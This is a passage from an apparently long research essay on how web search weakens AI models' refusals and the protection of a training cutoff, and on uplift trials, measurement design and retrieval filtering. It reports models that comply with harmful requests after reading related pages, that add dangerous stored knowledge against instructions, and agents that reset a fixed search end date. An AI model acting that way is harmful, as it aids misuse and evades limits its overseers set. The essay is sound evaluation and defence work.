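The difference between the agent and DEFER conditions supports part of this explanation. The models read the same page in both, but scored 0.22 points higher on average when they fetched it in response to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. DEFER also gives the model an extra message before the request, which might have lowered the score by itself. To check, the researchers added a friendly greeting before the usual agent prompt. Across the six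 models tested, the greeting lowered the score by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for DEFER.

The change of task cannot fully explain the higher score. Fetching an unrelated page involved the same steps but did not raise the score, and DEFER with a related page still scored 0.64 points above the control.

A third explanation is that a related page prompts the model to use dangerous knowledge it already has. An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. In others, it added details from its stored knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

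Nawal and colleagues studied where such details come from in two Qwen models. In answers that had become more harmful after the model read a page opposing the act, about nine in ten three-word sequences did not appear on the page. This is weak evidence that the details came from the model, since a paraphrase of the page would also change most of the sequences. The researchers then removed each model's tendency to refuse, had it answer without a page, and compared the new answers with the earlier ones. The earlier answer shared more of its vocabulary with the new answer than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger one. Both samples are small.

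They also rewrote the opposing pages, replacing the terms for the harmful subject with neutral words but keeping the warnings. The probability that the smaller Qwen model opened with a typical refusal word was 83 percent with no page, 18 percent with the original page and 65 percent with the rewritten page. The subject of the page therefore seems to matter more than its warnings. However, the list of refusal words included "I" and "Unfortunately", which could also begin a statement that the page lacks the information, so safety refusals may have recovered less than these figures suggest.

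When a model gives a dangerous answer that is not on the page, the best explanation is that it is recalling what it learned in training. The change of task helps explain why it does not refuse first. If this is right, a model trained without material on the subject, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, would have less to reveal after reading a harmless page.

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report that this can happen when some of the documents contain harmful text. The strength of the effect depends on the model's safety training and on the subject and amount of harmful text. Making a model more cautious about what it reads may therefore also make it less useful for harmless research.

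### Attempts to restore refusals

In Yu and colleagues' tests on SafeArena, the safety prompt recovered about 40 percent of the refusals that the models had lost. The benefit varied a lot between models. When the models had web access, adding the prompt raised Gemma's refusal rate from 61 to 79 percent, while Mistral's fell from 57 to 55 percent.

DEFER is a partial defence, and it did not make the models less useful. On harmless trivia questions, they averaged 85 percent accuracy with DEFER and 69 percent in the agent condition. But DEFER requires a link before the request arrives. This can work when a user pastes in a link, whereas a web search normally starts from the request.

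Nawal and colleagues tested several other defences, three of them with Llama Guard 3, a small classifier.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Classify the page alone | Flagged 19% of pages that opposed the act and 39% of pages that provided what the request asked for |
| Classify the request and the page together | Blocked 86% of harmful requests, but only 35% when the user asked for a summary of the same pages |
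| Replace the page with a summary | Reduced the rise in harm score from 0.92 to 0.58 |
| Supply only the most relevant passages | Reduced the rise in harm score from 0.92 to 0.88 |
| Classify the finished answer | Reduced the share of harmful answers from 46% to 5%, with a false-positive rate of 21 to 25% |

Classifying pages is not enough on its own, because a classifier is unlikely to flag a page of safety warnings. Selecting the most relevant passages keeps the text most closely related to the harmful request, and that relevance weakens the refusal.

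The classifier blocked 97 percent of the harmful requests when it read them without the page, more than when it read both. Screening the request alone is therefore the simplest of these defences, as long as the request reveals what the user wants. The classifier flagged none of the requests for a summary, although some of the pages contained detailed instructions.

Checking the finished answer reduced harm the most, but it also blocked many acceptable answers. Retrieval still had some effect with this check in place, as 3.6 percent of answers were harmful without retrieval and 5.1 percent were harmful in the agent condition.

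### Larger and newer models

The effect is smaller in some of the stronger models. When Nawal and colleagues gave six larger models pages that argued against the harmful act, the average score rose by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These averages exclude requests for copyrighted text, where the pages made four of the six models much less compliant.

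Retrieval weakens refusals less in larger models, but it still weakens them. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Gemma 3 on SafeArena. Access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 82 to 24 percent for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and from 91 to 70 percent for the largest (27 billion). They also tested Operator, a commercial agent from OpenAI. It refused 79 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, while the baseline model without tools refused 97 percent.

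All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and none of the four studies tested harmful requests on a leading 2026 model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The evidence on newer models comes from studies of other research questions.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on questions from real users, with web search on and off. A judging model found information that could directly enable harm in 4.7 percent of answers without search and 4.4 percent with it. This is mildly reassuring about everyday use, but most of the questions gave the models no reason to refuse. The statistical tests also checked only whether search reduced harmful answers, not whether it increased them.

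*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of refusal by giving ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions with no valid answer, such as ones based on a false premise. With search, the models abandoned between 20 and 67 percent of the correct refusals they had given without it. GPT-5.4 abandoned 36 percent, but search also corrected some of its other answers, so its overall rate of correct refusals fell only from 28.5 to 25.2 percent. Declining to answer a faulty question differs from declining to help a criminal, but the result shows that search can push even recent models towards answering when they should not.

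Recent models still fall back on stored knowledge. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that can refuse to return results and explain why. With this tool, smaller models usually declined to answer questions they could not support, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory. Blocking a search may therefore not prevent an answer if the model has already learned the facts. The questions were harmless, so the result does not show that either model would reveal dangerous knowledge.

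A direct test on current models would need a developer's permission. Indira Saravanan and Fraser have released their questions and ask researchers at these companies to run them and publish the results. To measure weaker refusals properly, those researchers would also have to let the models use their own knowledge in all four conditions.

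## What a model adds for a person who can search

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a dangerous question, the user might have found the same answer on Google. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to offer limited uplift where it can find harmful information with a search tool, as they write in a footnote to their study of filtered training data. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other means they already have.

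The footnote supports their case for filtering because, if it is right, a filtered model with a search tool is hardly more dangerous than the search engine alone. The footnote does not support relying on a training cutoff, however, because a user who can find a fact can also paste it into the prompt.

### When finding the fact is the whole job

The objection applies to O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, in which anyone who found the right abstract didn't need a model. Some misuse is similar, such as propaganda about that morning's news.

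It fits less well when the user does not know what to look for. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to probe Claude Mythos Preview for help with biological weapons. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts consistently praised its ability to compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. Several found it most helpful in the fields they knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those fields.

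A person may also find the right page but be unable to use it. Mozilla's security fixes are public, but few readers could turn one into a working attack on Firefox, as GLM 5.3 did. In biology, models have been less reliable at judging what they find. Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent using Mythos Preview and web search. No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

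A model's lower cost matters most when there are many targets, since it can research each one for far less than a person can. The objection that an attacker could search without a model is strongest when there is a single target and the attacker knows which fact to look for. It is weak for personalised mass fraud and for attacks built from public patches. Biological weapons fall in between, because much of the literature is public but a novice may not know which parts matter or how to apply them.

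### Four groups to compare

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team argues that researchers should compare a model with the most accessible alternative, which is the internet. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of browsing, an experiment needs four groups, or arms, that attempt the same task:

1. people working alone
2. people with a search engine
3. people with a model that cannot search
4. people with a model that can search

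If P is the share of each group that succeeds, then

danger the system adds = P(model with search) − P(search engine)

contribution of browsing = P(model with search) − P(model without search)

These two quantities can be very different, as these invented success rates show.

| Task | Alone | Search engine | Model without search | Model with search | System adds | Browsing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
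| Look up a recent fact | 5% | 80% | 10% | 85% | 5 points | 75 points |
| Solve a technical problem | 5% | 10% | 40% | 45% | 35 points | 5 points |

Browsing greatly improves the model's performance on the first task, but the user gains little because a search engine would have done nearly as well. In the second task, most of the danger comes from the model's own skill, so switching off its search tool would reduce the danger only a little.

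Kim and colleagues' phishing experiment measured only what browsing added. No group wrote the same emails with just a search engine, so the experiment does not show how much the whole system would add for a fraudster who can already search.

Even the contribution of browsing may overstate what a developer could achieve by turning off the model's search, because the user can still search by hand. Measuring that effect would require a fifth group that has a search engine and a model that cannot search.

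The search-engine group is also becoming artificial, because researchers have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now show. Many people can already use a capable model, so a new model may add less to their abilities than a comparison with plain search suggests.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers switched off.

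The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept the tasks separate and used safe materials. Participants received a goal but no instructions for each task, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

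The main outcome was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

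The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four tasks after the measuring exercise, more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

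Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large benefit from models of that period unlikely but leaves open whether there was any benefit.

The trial cannot isolate the effect of browsing, because both groups had the internet and no group had a model without it. People with models did fewer web searches of their own, which suggests the models replaced some of that searching. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text.

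A larger trial would be expensive. One of the researchers, writing for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), says this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 90 percent power would take about 350 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two success rates. A separate group without browsing would add hundreds more. Four new leading models came out during this trial, so the results of a longer one would be even further out of date.

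### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

In the DNA task, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have chosen the right DNA fragments, but only 12 assembled them correctly. This may seem to show that the participants had enough information and lacked only practical skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Many participants had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implied.

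Choosing the fragments required analyzing the particular DNA sequences in the trial. A web page could explain the method, but the participant or the model still had to apply it. A model should be more useful than a search engine for this kind of adaptation, but mid-2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

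In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their own and their colleagues' experience to argue that people rely too much on laboratory inexperience to protect against biological misuse, because the simplest route to it needs only basic skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

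### Biology problems at a computer

Trials that RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and OpenAI published in 2024 found that access to a model gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone in planning biological attacks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage on biology problems. In that trial, 57 novices worked on problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions.

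After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet and just over 17 percent with models, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a test of practical virology, novices with internet access scored 5.1 percent, while novices who also had models scored 27.7 percent. Because both groups could search, this is good evidence against the objection that models add little to what people can already find online. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question. They would have done much better if the answers had been easy to find by searching.

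The one exception was a long virology design task, on which the internet group scored 58.2 percent and the model group 53.4 percent. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned the task from finding literature into interpreting it. If so, models help a good deal by finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Their analysis of participants' written responses also suggests that correcting major errors explains more of the overall gain than gathering information does.

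This trial cannot isolate the effect of browsing either. The model group could use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, but only once an hour.

Anthropic tested newer models with people who had more training. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail.

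| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but that group had just six people. Nobody produced a complete procedure. The agent alone did about as well as the biologists with the model, which suggests that their searching and expertise added little. Anthropic has since released the stronger Mythos 5 and judges that, without safeguards, this model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

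### Attacks on practice systems

The evidence from software attacks has changed even faster. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half could use leading 2025 models, and half had no AI. Most differences between the groups in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

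On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Novices gained most on the early questions, so the models may have helped them mainly to get started. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, which probably reduced the benefit.

RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared people with AI agents. It concludes that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. If a novice would almost certainly fail with a search engine, the danger the system adds is roughly the agent's own success rate.

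## How to measure the protection that search removes

The human trials cost too much to repeat for every new model, and none of them isolated the effect of browsing. A tester can measure that effect more cheaply without human participants by giving the model harmless tasks that resemble steps in misuse. Some tasks need only facts from before the training cutoff, and the rest need newer ones. The model attempts every task once with search off and once with search on.

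### Four scores

The cutoff margin is how much worse a model does because the facts it needs are newer than its training data:

margin = score on older facts − score on newer facts

If search makes up for the cutoff, the margin shrinks. The share of it that search removes is

share removed = 1 − (margin with search / margin without search)

Take these invented scores:

| | Older facts | Newer facts | Margin |
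|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Search on | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The margin falls from 40 points to 5, so search removes 1 − 5/40, or 87.5 percent of it.

The tasks with older facts are necessary because search helps with those too. In this example, search adds 50 points on newer facts and 15 on older ones, perhaps because the model can check details it learned imperfectly in training. Only the 35-point difference comes from supplying facts from after the cutoff. A tester who ran only the newer tasks would attribute all 50 points to that.

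Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If each of the four cells has n tasks, the standard error of a margin between scores p₁ and p₂ is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 tasks per cell, the 95 percent interval for each margin is about 12 points either side. The remaining margin of 5 points could therefore be anywhere from −7 to 17, which is not distinguishable from zero. The interval for the share removed is about 53 percent to over 100 percent, so the tester can conclude only that search removed at least half of the margin. Narrowing the interval for a margin to 5 points either side would take about 600 tasks per cell. Repeating the same 100 tasks is not a substitute for adding new ones, because it averages out the random variation within each task but not the variation due to which tasks were chosen.

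The formula is useless when the margin without search is close to zero, because there is then almost no protection for search to remove. We should expect this for weapons that rest on decades-old science.

### Making the old and new tasks comparable

For the margin to be meaningful, the two sets of tasks must differ only in the age of their facts. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to meeting this condition but did not meet it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 percent. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company worried about contamination and built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new set. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent on the old set and 5.5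 percent on the new one.

These scores give margins of 61 points for Astra and 73 for Sol, but much of that may be unrelated to the cutoff. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while the newer set tests whether the model can run arbitrary code on the target. Some of the newer flaws may not allow this. Sol also reached a limit on the number of turns, and scored 11.5 percent with fewer limits. With only 20 flaws, sampling error alone is about 21 points either side of Astra's score.

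Part of the gap probably comes from stored knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra received the description and patch of a 2023 flaw but failed to exploit it. Astra then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to break in. Such recall works best against an old version of a program, which still contains other flaws that the model learned about in training.

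A tester can check whether one set is harder by giving both to people with a search engine, since people have no training cutoff, or to a model whose training data covers both. If the sets are equally hard, the model should score about the same on each, so any gap is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 in a similar way when they compared its forecasts with GPT-5.1's.

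The stated cutoff is also a poor dividing line between older and newer tasks, because the effective cutoff is often earlier and the model may lack some of the facts that the tester counts as old. If the model in the invented example lacked those facts for a quarter of the older tasks, it would score 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent on the older set, and the margin without search would shrink from 40 points to 30.

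A model may also have information from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

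Paleka and colleagues treat only the release date as a strict upper limit on what the weights contain. A careful tester would therefore take the older facts from well before the stated cutoff and the newer ones from after the release. For GPT-6 Astra, that would exclude everything from 30 April to 3 September 2026, including all the flaws in OpenAI's newer set. Plotting scores by month would also help, because an early effective cutoff would show up as a gradual decline before the stated date.

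### Refusals, weak searching and poor stand-ins

A model that refuses a question scores nothing for it, just like a model that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. Astra scored 63.33 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. That is equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

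Refusals distort the margin when they are more common in some cells than in others. Related pages can make a model refuse less, so its score may rise with search even if the pages gave it no new information. Harmless tasks reduce this problem but do not always eliminate it. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its comparisons on three scientific benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. Testers should report the refusal rate for each cell so readers can see whether it changed with search.

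Weak searching makes a cutoff look more protective than it is. If a model writes poor queries or ignores the right page, the margin stays wide with search on, but a better search tool could close it within months. The retrained gpt-oss model, for example, did not try its browser in most of its hacking puzzles. To detect weak searching, a tester can add a condition with the right document in the prompt, as in the open-book tests of filtered models. If a model scores 40 percent with search and 70 percent with the document, weak searching accounts for the 30-point difference, which an attacker would recover by finding the page by hand.

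Harmless test tasks can also leave out the step that makes a harmful task hard. Asking for the version number of last week's software release tests only whether a model can look something up. An attack on a new flaw also requires a working exploit, and even Astra scored only 39.0 percent when it had to build exploits for the newer V8 flaws. For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, and a quiz on recent papers would not test it.

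A better substitute task has the same steps as the harmful one but a harmless result. For example, the model could use a public report to reproduce a recent bug that has no security consequences, or write a personal invitation to a volunteer who has just changed jobs. To check that such tasks are good substitutes, a developer could run a few of the harmful ones under controlled conditions and see whether the same models do well at both.

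### Search with an end date

Switching search off removes access to old pages as well as new ones. To measure what the new pages contribute, a tester can add a test where search returns only pages from before the training cutoff. The gain from no search to this limited search is the value of looking up older text, and the further gain from limited to unlimited search is the value of newer text.

Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, built a search tool of this kind by sending an end date to Google with each query. They hid half or three-quarters of the words in the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs and asked agents to fill them in, with the end date set before or after the paper's publication. They measured how close each completed abstract was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match.

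The end date mattered less for stronger models. In one comparison on papers from 2015, the similarity score ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5, depending on the end date, but only from 0.91 to 0.93 for GPT-4o. Those papers came out years before either model's training cutoff, so GPT-4o could probably rely on what it had already learned.

Xian and colleagues saw this happen with the discovery of the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. When the search tool's end date was before 2008, an agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known at that date, and completed the abstract from stored knowledge. The facts in such a test must therefore be newer than both the model's cutoff and the search tool's end date. The agents also tended to reset the end date until the researchers told them not to, so it is safer to fix the date in software that the model cannot change.

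Even with a fixed end date, a search can return newer information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the end date to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question. For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the end date. For 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave the answer outright. A language model judged the pages, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76 percent of the pages the reviewers checked.

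The later information got in by four routes:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article about North Korea carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

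El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with pages free of later information, both close to what guessing would give. With the pages that leaked most, fewer than five per question on average, the score improved to 0.108. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that gave the answer and showed the model only the leaking pages. Leaks were also less common for recent end dates, with later information in about 27 percent of the pages when the end date was in 2025, compared with over 46 percent for 2021 and 2022.

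In a test of the cutoff, such leaks make older text look more useful than it is and newer text look less useful. Removing the leaking pages only partly solves the problem, because today's search engines use newer data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with an end date before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Searching a frozen copy of the web by simple word matching would avoid both problems. But this method would be worse at finding relevant pages than the tools people use, so it could understate what search adds.

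### When the agent finds the answer key

An agent with full web access may find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of this problem, from least to most serious:

1. **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include web addresses that point to the test, such as its name, before the agent opens any page.
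2. **Question-context leakage:** a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
3. **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and its answer.

The table shows how often an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found an answer key when tested on six sets of medical questions, and how accurate it was with search off and on.

| Test | Questions | Answer key found | Search off | Search on |
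|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical part) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Finding the answer greatly improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, 19 percent of its provisional answers were correct at the step where it found the answer, and 79 percent were correct one step later. Metadata and question wording did not reliably help.

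Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can raise scores by up to 4 percent. This figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on the 77 questions with no sign of contamination. Those 77 questions may have been harder than the rest. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to its overall score.

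The effect on MedMCQA was probably larger. The agent correctly answered 95 percent of the 507 questions for which it had found the answer. With search off, it got 72.5 percent of all questions right. If it would have got the same share of the 507 right without the leaked answers, those answers account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added.

Contamination can also be common but make little difference to scores. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 97 percent without search and 99 percent with search.

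Older test questions have had more time to spread across the web, so contamination will usually raise the score on older facts when search is on. That widens the remaining margin, so search appears to remove less protection than it does. A tester can block known copies of the test, since no attacker will find an answer key for a real target, and read the search logs for other copies. Information that an attacker could find, such as the published description of a software flaw, should stay available because blocking it would hide the danger that the test is meant to measure.

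### Agents that check what they already know

Search can also add less than it appears to when an agent already has an answer before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with BrowseComp, a widely used test of finding obscure facts online. Without tools, one model answered 44.5 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents did search, more than half of their queries were based on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in retrieved material.

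The researchers then let six models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell to 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without search. When the models found no confirmation, they often abandoned a correct answer.

To test search without this head start, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on six sources, including the US government's database of software flaws, and left out widely reported events. No model scored above 2 percent without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The new questions do not seem harder to research, since people using web search solved 31 percent of them and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions.

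A cutoff still gives some protection when a model can search, because the model has to look for the fact without a good guess at what it is. This protection is limited, because the best agents solved more of the new questions than the people did, even though the people had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. An attacker who already knows the identifying number of a new flaw can also give it to the agent to search for.

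These results come close to filling all four cells of the design, and they expose a weakness in the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores were as follows:

| | BrowseComp (older facts) | LiveBrowseComp (newer facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Search off, correct in any of four attempts | 20.4% | Below 2% |
| Search on, average of four attempts | 61.4% | 38.3% |

The two rows are scored differently, so the result is not exact. But the average score across four attempts cannot exceed the share of questions answered correctly in at least one attempt, so the margin without search was at most 20.4 points. With search, the margin was 23.1 points. By the formula, search removed none of the protection, even though it raised the score on newer facts from almost nothing to 38.3 percent.

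This happens because the formula counts points, and search added even more points on the older questions than on the newer ones. It also helps to express the score on newer facts as a share of the score on older ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share rose from under 10 percent without search to 62 percent with it. In the invented example, it rises from 33 to 93 percent. A tester should therefore publish all four scores, not just the share removed.

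### What OpenAI's system cards report

The text of the biology and cybersecurity sections in the GPT-6 Astra system card, the safety report published with the model, does not give scores for the same test with and without browsing. Astra could search the web when it predicted how well altered virus shells would package DNA, and when it attacked a browser and an operating system under expert supervision. ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, ran offline, and the security company Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. These tasks are so different that comparing their scores cannot show what the web added.

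OpenAI's older *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports "some uplift from browsing" on questions about practical knowledge of biological threats, but gives no figure in the text. OpenAI and its partners wrote these questions and never published them, so the agent could not have found an answer key. SecureBio found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited from using many sources, and about as well on tasks that benefited little. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

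OpenAI focused on runs without browsing for its capture-the-flag puzzles so that the models could not look up solutions. It had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43 percent on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, and that score fell after the company did more to remove contamination. As in the tests of gpt-oss, these precautions make the tests a better measure of skill but leave out the help an attacker could get from a published answer.

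OpenAI already has sets of older and newer V8 flaws. To fill the four cells, it would need to test the model on each set with and without web access, score both sets the same way, and not give the model the descriptions and patches in advance.

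## Filtering what a model retrieves

A search tool can remove the protection of a training cutoff. A developer can try to restore some of it through retrieval-time filtering, which means blocking or altering queries, sources or fetched pages before they affect the model's answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to break into a company through a flaw disclosed yesterday. The developer could stop the model's search query, keep the advisory describing the flaw out of the search index, or discard the page after the tool fetches it. The developer could also check the prompt, which contains both the request and the page, or the finished answer.

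### From the query to the answer

A query filter checks the search terms before the model has read anything new, but it can't check the purpose behind them. An administrator deciding what to patch and a criminal deciding what to attack would both search for the product's name and the word "vulnerability". A user can also split a dangerous question into several searches that look harmless. One remedy is to judge a series of queries together. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called SEAL-Tag that does this to limit what someone can piece together from many answers.

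Blocking whole websites takes less work, since the operator decides only once per site. It suits sites that exist mainly for crime, such as a market for stolen passwords, but not a useful site with a few dangerous pages. An attack on a new software flaw relies on the software maker's advisory or patch, and a search company that dropped those from its results would hurt everyone who needs to install the fix.

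Page filters can use the full text, but most existing ones look for tampering. The methods in the survey check for instructions hidden in a document, text that produces abnormal activations in the model, or figures that conflict with other sources. An accurate, unaltered advisory should pass all of these checks.

The same problem affects DeepResearchGuard, a more ambitious design for agents that research a subject and write long reports. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which has separate guards for the user's request, the research plan, the fetched pages and the finished report. The guards for the request, plan and report rate severity from 1 to 3, revise anything rated 1 or 2, and stop the process at 3. In tests on 828 requests with five models, the system raised the rate of successful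 defence by 16.53 percent and reduced over-refusal to 6 percent.

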